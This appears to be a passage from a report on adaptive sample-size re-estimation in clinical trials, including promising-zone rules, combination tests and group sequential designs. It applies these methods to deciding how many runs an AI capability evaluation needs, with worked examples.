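Mehta and Pocock base their case for the design on the sponsor's ability to commit money in stages, not on overall power. The sponsor of the schizophrenia trial might be unable or unwilling to pay for 690 patients upfront, when nobody knows whether the drug works. It can pay for 442, and if the true difference is 1.6 points, there is a 77% chance that it will never have to pay for more. If the result is promising, the sponsor can decide whether to spend more with better information. By then it has already spent the money for the first 208 patients, and the extra money raises the chance of success from 62% to 82%.

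Hsiao and colleagues show how this works in a trial for advanced pancreatic cancer. They measure the trial's size in events, meaning cases in which the cancer progressed or the patient died. With 280 events, it has about 92% power if the drug cuts the event rate by a third, but only 67% if the drug cuts the rate by a quarter. Getting 90% power for the smaller effect would take 500 events. The sponsor could afford the smaller trial but would find it hard to commit to the larger one in advance.

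They therefore propose paying for the trial in two instalments. The first covers 280 events. After 140 events, the statistician calculates conditional power for the smaller effect, and if the result is promising, a second instalment extends the trial to as many as 420 events. The zone starts where the extension can raise conditional power to at least 80%, at which point the original plan would have had a 55% chance of success. Hsiao and colleagues describe the 80% minimum as the return the funder requires on the second instalment.

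The biotechnology company Sunesis used a similar arrangement in VALOR, a trial of the leukaemia drug vosaroxin. Royalty Pharma, which invests in drugs in return for a share of later sales, agreed to pay Sunesis $25 million if the interim look led to an early stop for efficacy or a larger sample. In 2012 the trial's independent monitoring board found the result promising and recommended adding 225 patients, for a total of 675. Fierce Biotech's *Sunesis Pharmaceuticals to Implement One-Time Sample Size Increase* reports that this decision obliged Royalty Pharma to pay. Xconomy's *Sunesis Waits Out Suspenseful Final Year of Pivotal Leukemia Trial* (2013) reports that some investors nevertheless saw the increase as a bad sign.

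VALOR ended up with 711 patients and narrowly missed its main goal. *Emerging therapies for acute myeloid leukemia* gives the median survival as 7.5 months with vosaroxin and 6.1 months without it, with a p-value of 0.06. One failure is little evidence about the design, since even a trial with 80% conditional power fails one time in five. But it shows that a funder can pay to extend a trial with a "promising" interim result and the trial can still fail.

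Whether the staged approach is worthwhile depends on the sponsor. A large drug company runs many trials, so it can choose designs that succeed most often across all of them. A small company with one drug may care much more about that drug's chances once its trial is under way. In the pancreatic cancer example, lowering the minimum conditional power from 80% to 60% would raise overall power for the smaller effect from 74% to 78%. Hsiao and colleagues think that a small company might still prefer the stricter minimum, because it gives more assurance when the company has to raise the money.

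Edwards and colleagues are more cautious. They note that a gain in conditional power has no practical use unless overall power also rises. They also report Turnbull's warning that a company could use the design to attract investors. The company would plan a small trial around an implausibly large effect, then ask for more money when the interim effect was smaller, as expected.

The argument for committing money in stages applies only partly to AI testing. An institute or developer that tests many models is more like the large drug company. It rarely has to raise new money halfway through a test, and it should care most about how many real threshold crossings it detects for its total spending. An outside evaluator with a fixed contract to test one model is closer to Sunesis, and whether it does the extra runs could depend on a written promise of more money after a promising score.

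## Keeping the false-positive rate fixed when the sample grows after a look

An evaluator who extends a test after seeing half the results may raise or lower the false-alarm rate, depending on which results lead to an extension. Suppose the model's true success rate is exactly at the 50% threshold, so that declaring a crossing would be a mistake. If the model has 27 successes after 50 runs of the 100-run test, where the pass mark is 61, it needs 34 from the next 50 to pass and has about a 0.8% chance of getting them. If the evaluator extends the test to 200 runs, where the ordinary pass mark is 115, the model needs 88 successes from the next 150. It has about a 2.1% chance of getting those, so the extension has more than doubled the risk of a false alarm.

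With 31 successes at the look, extending to 200 runs instead lowers the same model's chance of passing by luck, from about 10.1% under the original plan to about 8.3%. The promising-zone rule works because it extends tests only when doing so lowers this chance. Statisticians have also developed corrections that work whatever the interim result is.

### How far the error can rise

Proschan and Hunsberger worked out the worst case in 1995. Imagine investigators testing a drug that does nothing. They look at the results once, choose whatever sample size now gives them the best chance of a significant result, and apply the usual pass mark of 1.96 as if they had planned that size all along. Their best choice depends on the interim result, z₁:

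- If z₁ is already 1.96 or more, they stop and declare success.
- If z₁ is between 0 and 1.96, they continue to a total of n₁ × (1.96/z₁)² patients, where n₁ is the number at the look. At that size, the trend so far would bring them exactly to 1.96.
- If z₁ is negative, they enrol as many more patients as they can, so that the bad start fades. Their chance of success then approaches 2.5%.

Averaged over all interim results, the false-positive rate is α + ¼e^(−z_α²/2), where α is the intended rate and z_α the matching pass mark. An intended 2.5% becomes 6.2%, and an intended 5% becomes 11.5%. *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials* (Graf, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) gives the same figures and shows that the rate can rise further when investigators have more freedom to change the trial. If they can also drop the weaker of two drugs at the interim look, the 2.5% can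 become 8.9%. If they have one drug but can change how many later patients get it and how many get the control, the 2.5% can become 10.6%, but only if they know the control group's true average.

Graf and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone would run a trial like that. A more realistic mistake is to try to rescue weak results. Suppose investigators look at the data halfway through, double the planned sample size if z₁ is below 1.2, and otherwise leave it unchanged. Their false-positive rate is about 3.1%, a much smaller increase but still above the 2.5% limit.

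Cui, Hung and Wang (1999) took up the problem because of a real trial, which Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Statistics and Uncertainty Adjustments in Efficient Adaptive Design*, describe as a late-stage trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks in patients having coronary bypass surgery. At an interim look, the drug had reduced heart attacks by only half as much as the investigators had assumed, which led to a proposal to raise the maximum sample size. In simulations, Cui, Hung and Wang found that increasing the sample size in response to an interim effect substantially raised the type I error in most practical situations.

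Changing the sample size can raise the false-positive rate if the change depends on the interim effect, but changes made for other reasons are usually harmless. According to the guide *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, re-estimating the sample size without knowing which patients got which treatment usually has a negligible effect on the error rate, provided the sample is fairly large. Investigators can, for instance, use the spread of the pooled results to correct a bad guess about how much patients vary. An evaluator testing one model can't do this, because there is no control group and the pooled success count is itself the result.

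### Combination tests

One remedy is to analyse the data from before and after the look separately, then combine the two results with a formula chosen in advance. Bauer and Köhne proposed a simple version in 1994 that uses p-values. *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation* (Jennison, 2024) explains it step by step. A one-sided p-value is the chance, if the drug does nothing, of a result at least as good as the one observed.

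The investigators calculate p₁ from the first stage, choose the size of the second stage, and calculate p₂ from the second-stage patients alone. They declare success if p₁ × p₂ is small enough. If the drug does nothing, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This remains true of p₂ whatever the investigators saw in the first stage, because the second-stage patients are new and the calculation of p₂ takes their number into account.

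The chance that the product of two such numbers falls below some value c is c(1 − ln c). Setting this equal to 2.5% gives c = 0.0038. In the schizophrenia trial, an interim z₁ of 1.5 has a p-value of 0.067. The p-value from the later patients must therefore be below 0.0038/0.067 = 0.057, whether the investigators enrol 234 of them or 676. R. A. Fisher proposed the formula in 1932 for combining the results of several studies.

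The other common version combines z-values. Cui, Hung and Wang, and separately Lehmacher and Wassmer, proposed tests of this kind in 1999. If z₂ is the result from the later patients alone, the investigators declare success when:

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ > 1.96

The squares of the two weights must add to 1. Investigators normally set the weights according to the planned sizes of the two stages. In the schizophrenia trial, the first stage had 208 of the planned 442 patients, so w₁ is √(208/442), or 0.69, and w₂ is √(234/442), or 0.73. If z₁ is 1.5, z₂ from the later patients must be at least 1.28 (a p-value of 0.10). The product test is stricter in this case.

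Jennison stresses that the weights must stay fixed after the look. If the investigators enlarged the second stage and recalculated the weights to match, they would get the ordinary z for all the patients together, with the inflated error rate that the test was meant to prevent.

### Preserving the conditional error

Müller and Schäfer found a more general remedy. Their method starts from the conditional error, which is the chance that a useless drug will go on to succeed, given the results so far. It is like conditional power, except that the calculation assumes no effect instead of projecting the observed one. For a trial with one look and a planned total of n patients, the conditional error is:

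A(z₁) = 1 − Φ( (z_α√n − z₁√n₁) / √(n − n₁) )

In the schizophrenia trial, A is 10% when z₁ is 1.5. The trial's 2.5% limit is the average of A over all the interim results that a useless drug could produce. A can be higher than 2.5% at this result because a useless drug rarely does that well at the look.

The investigators can therefore change the rest of the trial as they like, provided the new plan's conditional error is no higher than the original plan's. Here, that means a useless drug can have at most a 10% chance of succeeding from this point on. If they would follow this rule whatever the interim result, the false-positive rate averaged over all interim results cannot exceed 2.5%.

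Gao, Liu and Mehta (2013), in *Exact Inference for Adaptive Group Sequential Designs*, say that the weighted test allows only the sample size to change, whereas Müller and Schäfer's method also allows investigators to add looks, move them or concentrate on a subgroup of patients. Investigators don't have to specify the change in advance, but they have to keep testing the same hypothesis, so an evaluator can't use the method alone to decide how to combine runs from different elicitation methods.

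It works even for a trial planned without an interim look, as Kunzmann, Grayling and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conditional Power and Friends*. The investigators still can't stop at an unplanned look and declare success, because a useless drug would then have a 100% chance of success, which is always more than the original plan allowed from that point. Likewise, an evaluator can't stop and declare a result after a very high halfway score unless the plan already included a pass mark for that look.

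Kunzmann and colleagues would reserve the method for unexpected events, such as new evidence from another trial, a practical obstacle, or a change in the sponsor's goals. They think a sponsor who already expects to react to the interim effect should build the best reaction into the original design. The promising-zone rule does plan the reaction in advance, although a design chosen for efficiency might set quite different sample sizes.

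### Why no correction is needed above 50%

Chen, DeMets and Lan showed in *Increasing the sample size when the unblinded interim result is promising* (2004) that some extensions need no correction. If investigators increase the sample size only when conditional power, based on the trend so far, is above 50%, they can use the ordinary test and pass mark without raising the false-positive rate.

Broberg (2013), in *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size does not inflate*, gives an elementary proof and restates the condition in terms of the interim result:

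z₁ ≥ z_α × √(n₁/n)

For a look halfway through the trial, this means a z₁ of at least 1.39. The right-hand side is the interim result that would lead to a final result exactly at the pass mark if the trend continued. A higher interim result would lead to a final result above the pass mark.

If the drug does nothing, any lead at the look is due to luck, and later patients will on average add nothing to it. When the lead is already large enough to be on course for success, adding patients lowers a useless drug's chance of succeeding, because their results tend to dilute the lead. When the lead is small, the drug needs more luck to succeed, and a longer trial gives it more opportunities. The model with 31 successes is in the first situation, and the one with 27 is in the second.

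Chen and colleagues extended the result to trials that can also stop early for success. The 50% condition still controls the false-positive rate when there is one interim look, and in their simulations the rate was also well controlled with two or more looks.

The proof assumes that results follow a bell curve, but a success count does so only approximately. Broberg therefore also derives a condition for comparing a single success rate with a fixed value, which is the kind of test a capability threshold requires. In simulations, this condition was accurate with as few as 20 observations at the look. The protection holds on average over the possible interim counts, but the conditional error can rise slightly for some of them. An evaluator with a small test can check this by calculating the exact binomial probabilities for each count that would lead to an extension.

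### Below 50%: the adjusted pass mark

Mehta and Pocock set the lower edge of the promising zone below 50% with the help of a pass mark that Gao, Ware and Mehta (2008) had derived in *Sample size re-estimation for adaptive sequential design in clinical trials*. If the investigators change the total from n to n′ patients, the pass mark that keeps the conditional error exactly the same is:

c = [ √((n′ − n₁)/(n − n₁)) × (z_α√n − z₁√n₁) + z₁√n₁ ] / √n′

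The ordinary test does not raise the false-positive rate when c is 1.96 or less. If c is higher, the investigators need to use c as the cutoff to avoid a higher false-positive rate. If only the sample size changes, applying c to all the data gives the same decision as the weighted test with the originally planned weights.

Consider a trial that plans 200 patients, with an interim look after 100, a target of 90% conditional power and a cap of 400 patients. If z₁ at the interim look is 1.25, the sample size formula gives about 600 patients, so the trial grows to the cap. If z₁ is 0.5, reaching 90% would take more than 5,000 patients, and the promising-zone rule would leave the trial at 200. Suppose the investigators double the sample to 400 anyway.

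| | z₁ = 1.25 | z₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional error with 200 patients | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Conditional error with 400 patients and a pass mark of 1.96 | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Adjusted pass mark for 400 patients | 1.94 | 2.22 |
| Chance of success with 200 patients if the trend continues | 39% | 4% |
| Chance with 400 patients and the adjusted pass mark | 74% | 8% |

The running totals (z times the square root of the number of patients) show why the two cases differ. With a z₁ of 1.25, the total is 12.5 after 100 patients. To pass at 200 patients, it must rise by 15.2 to 27.7. Chance typically moves it by about 10 (one standard deviation) over those 100 extra patients, so a useless drug passes only if chance raises the total by at least 1.52 standard deviations. To pass at 400 patients, the total must rise by 26.7. Chance typically moves it by 17.3 over the 300 extra patients, so the required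 rise is 1.54 standard deviations. Doubling the trial from 200 to 400 patients therefore makes a false success slightly less likely, and the usual cutoff of 1.96 is safe.

If z₁ is 0.5, the running total is only 5. A useless drug then needs 2.27 standard deviations of luck to pass at 200 patients, but only 1.97 at 400. To cancel that advantage, the investigators must raise the pass mark to 2.22. At that mark, the 200 extra patients raise the chance of success from 4% to only 8%, which would hardly justify the cost.

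When conditional power is below 50%, an extension can also be too small for the ordinary pass mark of 1.96 to be safe. With a z₁ of 1.25, extending to 240 patients instead of 400 gives an adjusted pass mark of about 1.97, so the ordinary test is very slightly too lenient. The trial would have to grow to about 323 patients before 1.96 was safe. Broberg's formula gives the same 36% minimum as Mehta and Pocock's for doubling a trial after a halfway look, but a 43% minimum for extending one from 110 patients to 150. Below about 13%, even an unlimited extension would not be safe.

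This explains why a sponsor can't lower the cap after the trial starts without checking the error rate again. It also affects an evaluator who plans to double the number of runs after a promising score but has to stop partway because the model's release date is close. If the interim conditional power was above 50%, any number of additional runs chosen at the look is safe with the ordinary pass mark. If it was 40%, the evaluator needs to calculate c for the shorter extension. (Stopping partway because of how the additional runs are going would be another look at the results, which these formulas don't cover.)

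A cautious evaluator could calculate c every time and use the higher of c and the ordinary pass mark, 1.96. This keeps the false-positive rate within its limit for any extension decided at the look, even one that doesn't follow the written rule. Inside the promising zone, c is no higher than 1.96, so the pass mark is the same as in the ordinary test.

### What each remedy costs

The weighted test gives less weight to later patients when a trial grows. In the schizophrenia trial, with a z₁ of 1.5, the second stage grows from 234 patients to 416, but its overall weight stays the same. Each later patient therefore counts √(234/416), or 75%, as much as an earlier one. If a trial doubles its total sample size after a halfway look, each later patient counts 58% as much.

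The weighted test wastes some information. In the schizophrenia trial enlarged to 624 patients, it has about the power of an ordinary test with 612. In the trial that grows from 200 patients to 400, it has about the power of an ordinary test with 373. These losses seem modest for a method that works with any extension, although Bartroff and Lai cite a more general proof that such adaptive tests are inefficient because they do not use the data in the most informative way.

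Unequal weights are also hard to defend to outsiders. A drug with the same total number of successes could pass if more of them came early and fail if more came late. Graf and colleagues quote a complaint that adjusted tests "appear mysterious to all but the specialist in adaptive design", and Bartroff and Lai suggest that the unnatural statistics may be one reason adaptive trials were adopted slowly. The adjusted pass mark looks more familiar, since every patient counts equally in the final z, but it depends on the trial's early results. For example, a z of 1.95 after 400 patients passes if z₁ was 1.25 and fails if it was 0.5.

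Mehta and Pocock's approach avoids both complications but is slightly too strict. With a halfway look, a cap of twice the plan and a 90% target, the false-positive rate is about 2.4% instead of 2.5%. The loss of power is tiny. With a z₁ of 1.25, the ordinary pass mark gives a 73% chance of success if the trend continues, compared with 74% for the adjusted one. More importantly, investigators can't use the ordinary test for extensions outside the zone.

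None of these tests gives an unbiased estimate of the effect. The ordinary average over all patients is slightly off because the interim result affects how many patients are enrolled. In the schizophrenia trial, if the drug improves scores by 2 points, an interim result in the promising zone is below the true effect. The extra patients tend to pull these low results up, but the highest interim results get no extra patients to pull them down, so the final estimates are on average a little too high. If the drug does nothing, a promising result is above the true effect, and the extra patients tend to pull it down, which makes the estimates on average a little too low. The average error is only about 0.02 points in either case.

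The error can be much larger in an individual trial that grew. Suppose z₁ is 1.5, which corresponds to an observed difference of 1.56 points, and the trial grows to 624 patients. If the drug does nothing, the final estimate will average about 0.52 points, because a third of the patients come from the first stage, where the difference arose by chance. Without the extension, the estimate would have averaged 0.73, so extending the trial reduces the error.

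Investigators can get a better estimate from the weighted test, which gives the two stages' observed differences fixed weights. In this example, the weights are 40% for the first 208 patients and 60% for the other 416. If the later patients improve by 1.2 points more than the control group, the weighted estimate is 1.34 points and the ordinary average is 1.32. The weighted estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

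Gao, Liu and Mehta extend this to trials with several looks and more complicated changes. They find the result that would have been equally extreme in the original, unchanged trial, then apply the established methods for that trial to get an estimate and a confidence interval. Earlier methods usually produced wider intervals than necessary. Statisticians are still comparing the methods. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (2025) examines whether each method's interval agrees with the decision from the test.

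Developers and regulators will also want to know how far a model is above or below the threshold, so the quality of the estimate matters. The evaluator could report the scores from before and after the look separately, next to the combined estimate. If the setup stays fixed, the later runs alone give an unbiased estimate of the success rate, because their results did not affect the decision to extend. This estimate is less precise than one that uses all the runs.

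## How much to add, and whether planned sequential looks do better

Combination tests and adjusted pass marks keep the false-alarm rate within its limit for almost any extension, so they don't determine how large the extension should be. Under the promising-zone rule, a trial grows until conditional power reaches its target or the trial's size reaches the cap. In 2015, Jennison and Turnbull tested this rule on the schizophrenia trial and found that simpler designs reach the same power with fewer patients.

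### The same power from simpler designs

They judged each design by its overall power and its average number of patients, both calculated across all possible interim results. If two designs have the same power at every effect size, the one that needs fewer patients on average is better.

If the true difference is 1.6 points, the promising-zone rule raises power from 61% to about 65%, well short of the 80% the investigators wanted. A fixed trial of 490 patients, with no interim look, has practically the same power at every effect size, and so does a group sequential trial with at most 514 patients. Under the rules Jennison sets out for the group sequential trial, the investigators stop after 208 results and declare success if z is at least 2.54, or stop for futility if z is 0.12 or less. Otherwise they continue to 514 patients and declare success if the final z is at least 2.00.

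The three designs need these average numbers of patients:

| True difference | Promising-zone rule | Fixed trial | Group sequential trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 464 | 490 | 460 |
| 1 point | 492 | 490 | 489 |
| 1.6 points | 499 | 490 | 491 |
| 2 points | 491 | 490 | 484 |
| Largest possible size | 884 | 490 | 514 |

The group sequential trial needs fewer patients than the promising-zone rule in every row, even though stopping early saves only 98 patients, because another 208 have already joined by the time the first 208 have final scores. The fixed trial does slightly better than the promising-zone rule for differences between 1 and 2 points, which matter most here, but worse if the drug does nothing. The gaps in average size are small, at most 9 patients if the drug works, but the gap in the largest possible size is much bigger.

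### How planned looks work

A group sequential design needs a pass mark for each look. Statisticians often set these by "error spending", which divides the 2.5% false-alarm allowance among the looks. One common formula gives the amount spent by the time a fraction t of the data is in:

α(t) = α × t^ρ

With ρ = 1, a halfway look uses half of the 2.5-percentage-point allowance, and z must reach 2.24 to pass there. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (Anderson and Pedley, 2026) sets ρ at 3.275. A halfway look then uses only 0.26 percentage points, so z must reach 2.80 for an early success, but the final pass mark stays close to 1.96. Investigators can choose a low ρ if they badly want an early answer, or a high one if they expect to need all the data.

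Each pass mark depends only on the data collected so far, so investigators can recalculate it if a look comes earlier or later than planned. Lewis (2023), in *An Introduction to Group Sequential Methods*, adds that error spending can accommodate an unplanned look. However, the results so far must not prompt that look, or the false-alarm rate can rise.

A futility boundary works the same way, except that it spends the allowance for missing a drug that works. It can be binding or non-binding. The final pass mark of 2.00 in Jennison's example assumes a binding boundary, so the investigators must stop if z is 0.12 or less. If they continued anyway, the false-alarm rate would be about 2.6%. Lewis considers non-binding boundaries more common, and they are safer for an evaluator who might want to keep testing a model after a poor score.

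More looks reduce the average size of a trial but increase its maximum. Jennison gives figures for the most efficient designs with 90% power, compared with a fixed trial of the same power:

| Analyses, including the last | Average size | Maximum size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 113% |
| 3 | 65% | 123% |
| 5 | 59% | 138% |
| 10 | 54% | 160% |

The averages give equal weight to a drug that does nothing and a drug that works as planned, and they assume results arrive immediately. On these figures, an evaluator who would otherwise need 200 runs would use about 146 on average with one interim look, and at most 226. Going from 5 analyses to 10 would save only about 9 more runs on average.

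### Where the promising-zone rule overspends

Jennison points out that using the observed effect twice, which Glimm criticized, also makes the new sample size very sensitive to small differences in the interim result. In the schizophrenia trial, a z₁ of 1.2 adds 442 patients, while a z₁ of 1.7 adds only 35.

Large extensions are inefficient because each additional patient helps less than the one before. Suppose the true difference is 1.6 points and z₁ is 1.2. The first 89 extra patients raise the chance of success from 53% to 64%, or about 0.12 percentage points each. The other 353 raise it to 89%, or about 0.07 percentage points each, and the last patient adds 0.04 percentage points.

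If z₁ is 0.8, the rule adds no patients, although one more would raise the chance of success by 0.13 points. Shifting some patients from the first case to the second would therefore increase overall power without using more patients overall. Jennison and Turnbull found that the best opportunities to add patients often lie outside the zone in which the ordinary test is valid, so they recommend using a combination test and no longer limiting increases to that zone.

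### A price per patient

Jennison and Turnbull propose choosing the total sample size, n₂, that maximizes:

CP(z₁, n₂) − γ × (n₂ − 442)

Jennison and Turnbull calculate conditional power (CP) assuming a true difference of 1.6 points, whatever the interim result, so chance variation in the interim data affects the calculation only once. The constant γ is the smallest gain in CP that justifies adding one patient. Jin, Wu and Deng (2025), in *Optimal and Efficient Sample Size Re-estimation*, report that Jennison and Turnbull set γ at 0.25/(4σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of 7.5 points. This gives 0.0011, so the trial keeps growing as long as nine more patients raise CP by at least one percentage point.

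With a minimum of 442 patients and a maximum of 884, the two rules give these totals:

| z₁ | Promising-zone rule | Fixed price per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 442 | 555 |
| 0.8 | 442 | 571 |
| 1.0 | 442 | 555 |
| 1.2 | 884 | 531 |
| 1.5 | 624 | 490 |
| 2.0 | 442 | 442 |

The price rule adds patients for any z₁ between about 0.4 and 1.8, but the trial never exceeds about 575 patients. If the true difference is 1.6 points, the trial averages about 480 patients, compared with 499 under the promising-zone rule.

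Averaged over all interim results, conditional power is the trial's overall power, and n₂ is its average size. A rule that maximizes the formula at every possible z₁ therefore also maximizes overall power minus γ times average size. This makes the rule optimal, because another rule with the same power and fewer patients on average would have to exceed that maximum.

The proof compares only rules with the same interim look, size limits and combination test, and it applies only if the drug has the assumed effect. If the drug has no effect, for example, the price rule averages about 472 patients, 8 more than the promising-zone rule.

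Jennison and Turnbull call Mehta and Pocock's broad framework valuable if investigators avoid these pitfalls, and their own rule is a version of it.

### Why sponsors might still prefer the promising zone

Mehta and Pocock called Jennison and Turnbull's earlier work on efficient designs "of limited practical value for sponsors of industry trials". They argued that overruns, the patients who join while the investigators wait for interim results, limit what early stopping can save. They also argued that sponsors find it difficult to commit to a large trial upfront.

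The 514-patient design does better than the original rule even when every waiting patient counts towards its size, so the overrun argument does not justify the original rule. But the 514-patient design does waste information when it stops early, because the hypothesis test leaves out the waiting patients' results. The price rule continues the trial and uses those results.

Jennison's answer on commitment is that every design needs access to its maximum sample size, which is 884 patients for the promising-zone rule. But if the true difference is 1.6 points, the trial has only about a 4% chance of growing to 884. A sponsor who cannot find the extra money can finish the trial at the original 442, although its power is then 61%.

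Hsiao and colleagues accept the price rule as the standard of comparison and measure what their own design gives up. For the same average number of events in the pancreatic cancer trial, the price rule has 2 to 3 percentage points more overall power than their design with its 80% minimum for conditional power. (The comparison slightly favours the price rule, because they retune it for each possible effect.)

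But the price rule calls for some extensions that Hsiao and colleagues think most sponsors would refuse. At the lower edge of its zone, it adds 140 events to raise conditional power from 16% to 39%, and the trial will probably still fail. When they add the 80% minimum to the price rule, the two designs have matching power at every effect size they tested. The minimum therefore accounts for the 2 to 3 points of lost power.

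For the schizophrenia trial, the new design had slightly more power than the original promising-zone rule at the same average sample size. Power was 67% versus 65% at a true difference of 1.6 points, and 84% versus 83% at 2 points.

Mehta and three colleagues extended this work in a 2022 paper on optimal zones. Cytel, the trial-design company where several of them work, summarizes the paper in *How and Why to Implement Optimal Adaptive Promising Zone Designs* (2022). The researchers derive rules that maximize either overall or conditional power, and find that enlarging a trial to detect a pessimistic effect slightly reduces overall power. They also offer a Bayesian version for sponsors who do not want to base the decision on a single smallest effect. The sponsor assigns probabilities to a range of possible effects, updates them after the interim look and averages over them. An evaluator could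 do the same with a range of success rates above a capability threshold.

Anderson and Pedley, statisticians at Merck, made the most recent comparison. In their example, earlier studies put a drug's benefit between 0.27 and 0.33 standard deviations. A two-look trial with at most 306 patients has 80% power at 0.33 but only 63% at 0.27. They tried three ways of extending this trial. Two set the new size by conditional power, one at the observed effect and the other at the planned effect, and the third used the same larger size for every extension. They tuned all three to have about 69% power at 0.27, then found a larger group sequential trial with the same power.

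No design has the smallest average sample size at every effect. At an effect of 0.27, the planned-effect version averages 317 patients, the single-size version 327 and the larger group sequential trial about 329. The group sequential trial never needs more than 366 patients, but the observed-effect version can need 612.

All four still fall well short of 80% power at 0.27. A group sequential trial that reaches 80% there needs up to 570 patients, and about 480 on average. Anderson and Pedley conclude that it is easy to build a very inefficient conditional power design, and that a group sequential trial will often be the better choice. Lewis, who works at GSK, considers it an open question which approach is more efficient, and thinks the answer depends on the case. In these examples, a well-chosen extension rule and a well-chosen group sequential design differ by only a few per cent in average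 sample size.

### A price that depends on the evidence

Jin and colleagues object that the price rule adds too many patients after weak results. It assumes a true difference of 1.6 points even when the interim data suggest that the drug does nothing. In the schizophrenia trial, it adds the most patients when z₁ is about 0.7, a result that is slightly more likely if the drug has no effect than if the true difference is 1.6 points.

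They let the price vary with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the interim result is if the drug does nothing than if it has the assumed effect. In their example, the new price is the old one multiplied by:

0.62 + 0.65 × likelihood ratio

When z₁ is 0.8, the ratio is about 0.95 and the penalty for adding patients rises by 24%, which keeps the trial at 442 patients instead of 571. When z₁ is 1.5, the ratio is 0.32 and the penalty falls by 17%, so the trial grows to 544 patients instead of 490.

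Jin and colleagues chose these numbers so that both rules have the same average size if the drug works. In their simulations, the new rule had 64% power, compared with 64.3% for the fixed-price rule. If the drug does nothing, the new rule averages about 457 patients, compared with 472 for the fixed-price rule. Giving up 0.3 percentage points of power to enroll 15 fewer patients when the drug doesn't work seems reasonable for a sponsor that expects many of its drugs to fail. They also prove that any rule with higher power, or with a smaller average size either when the drug works or when it doesn't, must do worse than theirs on another of these measures.

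A second version uses money to set the minimum gain in conditional power that justifies adding a patient. If a patient costs c, a successful trial of an effective drug earns V, and the drug has probability p of being effective after the look, that minimum is c/(V × p). Suppose a patient costs $100,000, success is worth $100 million, and the sponsor initially gave the drug a 50% chance of working. A z₁ of 1.2 raises that chance to 66%, so an extra patient must add at least 0.15 percentage points to conditional power. A z₁ of 0.5 lowers it to 40%, and the minimum becomes 0.25 points. An evaluator could replace the sponsor's earnings with the harm avoided by detecting a real threshold crossing, though that is much harder to quantify.

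The same mathematics can show how much gain in conditional power an existing rule implicitly requires from each additional event. Jin and colleagues apply it to Hsiao and colleagues' pancreatic cancer design, where the zone starts at a z₁ of about 1.19. Just below that point, the rule adds no events, even though one more would raise conditional power by 0.24 points. At a z₁ of 1.63, it adds events that each raise conditional power by less than 0.08 points. Someone who cared only about overall power would not make both choices, but a sponsor who needs to assure investors of an 80% chance of success might.

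### When results arrive late

Overruns also affect trials that re-estimate their sample size. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of sample size* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2026) simulated trials that do this by updating their estimate of how much patients vary, without looking at the treatment effect. The trials were planned for 202 patients over 24 months and updated the estimate using data from the first 70.

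The damage depended on whether the original plan was too large or too small. When patients varied less than expected and the trial needed only 129, a 10-month wait for results gave it about an 80% chance of recruiting more patients than its new estimate required. When the trial needed 290, most of the patients recruited during the wait were useful anyway.

A trial of the drug mepolizumab shows how this happens. The plan was to enroll 80 patients and re-estimate the number needed after 60, but each result took 32 weeks. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that at about six recruits a month, about 48 more patients would have joined during the wait. That would have brought the total to 108, eight more than the new estimate of 100.

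They conclude that delay harms sample size re-estimation less than it harms designs that stop early. For group sequential trials, they cite earlier work in which a delay longer than half the recruitment period could eliminate the savings from stopping early. The study did not test the promising-zone rule, but that rule never cuts a trial below its original size, so the trial usually still needs the patients who join while results are pending. This supports Mehta and Pocock's view that slow results favour starting with a small trial and extending it.

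AI evaluators can usually avoid the problem because a run typically finishes in hours or days, not 26 weeks, unless human experts have to grade the output or take part in the test. But launching many runs in parallel can also cause overruns. If all 100 runs are under way at the halfway look, stopping early saves almost nothing. Launching them in batches makes the test slower but preserves the savings.

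### Choosing and funding the design

Before testing starts, an evaluator choosing an extension rule should calculate its overall power and average number of runs for several true success rates at and above the threshold. The evaluator should then compare the rule with a fixed test of the same average size and a group sequential test with the same power. If the rule does worse than both, the evaluator needs another reason to use it, such as a funder who will pay for more runs only after a promising score.

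The evaluator should also secure the maximum budget in advance, because the calculated power assumes that every extension required under the rule happens. If the schizophrenia trial's sponsor funded only half of the extensions, the rule's 4-point gain in overall power would shrink to about 2 points. For an AI test, the budget has to cover computing and staff time, and the schedule has to leave enough days before the planned release to finish the extra runs.

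## Adding runs to a capability test without changing the elicitation

The statistical methods from clinical trials apply best when the evaluator adds runs and keeps everything else, including the model version and the scoring, as it was before the interim look. Even a change meant only to reduce noise can violate this condition. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering a model's sampling temperature (which controls how random its output is) to get steadier scores, because this can also change the average score.

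The evaluator should also shuffle the tasks before starting. If the easy ones come first, the interim score will be too high, and the evaluator may extend a test that wasn't promising.

### A test with 200 planned runs

Suppose the capability threshold is a 20% success rate on a hacking task. The null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is at most 20%.

An evaluator could instead use the null hypothesis that the model is above the threshold. A significant result would then clear the model, and a type I error would mean clearing a model that is actually above the threshold. The promising scores would lie below 20%, and the extra runs would improve the developer's chance of showing that the model is below the threshold.

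With the first version of the null, the evaluator plans 200 runs, each on a different task, and looks at the results after 100. The cap is 400 runs and the target conditional power is 90%. A model exactly at the threshold would average 20 successes in the first 100 runs, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4. The interim z is therefore the number of successes above 20, divided by 4. Putting that z into the promising-zone formulas gives these results:

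| Successes in first 100 | z | Conditional power with 200 runs | New total | Successes needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.50 | 4% | 200 | 52 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 22% | 200 | 52 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 39% | 400 (the cap; the formula gives 603) | 96 |
| 26 | 1.50 | 59% | 390 | 94 |
| 27 | 1.75 | 77% | 274 | 68 |
| 28 | 2.00 | 89% | 206 | 53 |
| 29 | 2.25 | 96% | 200 | 52 |

The promising zone is 25 to 28 successes in the first 100 runs. If the model succeeds 26 times, the evaluator extends the test to about 390 runs, and the model needs 94 successes in total, or 68 from the next 290 runs. If it succeeds only 22 times, it would need 30 successes from the next 100 runs to reach the pass mark, which is unlikely, so the test ends at 200 runs as planned.

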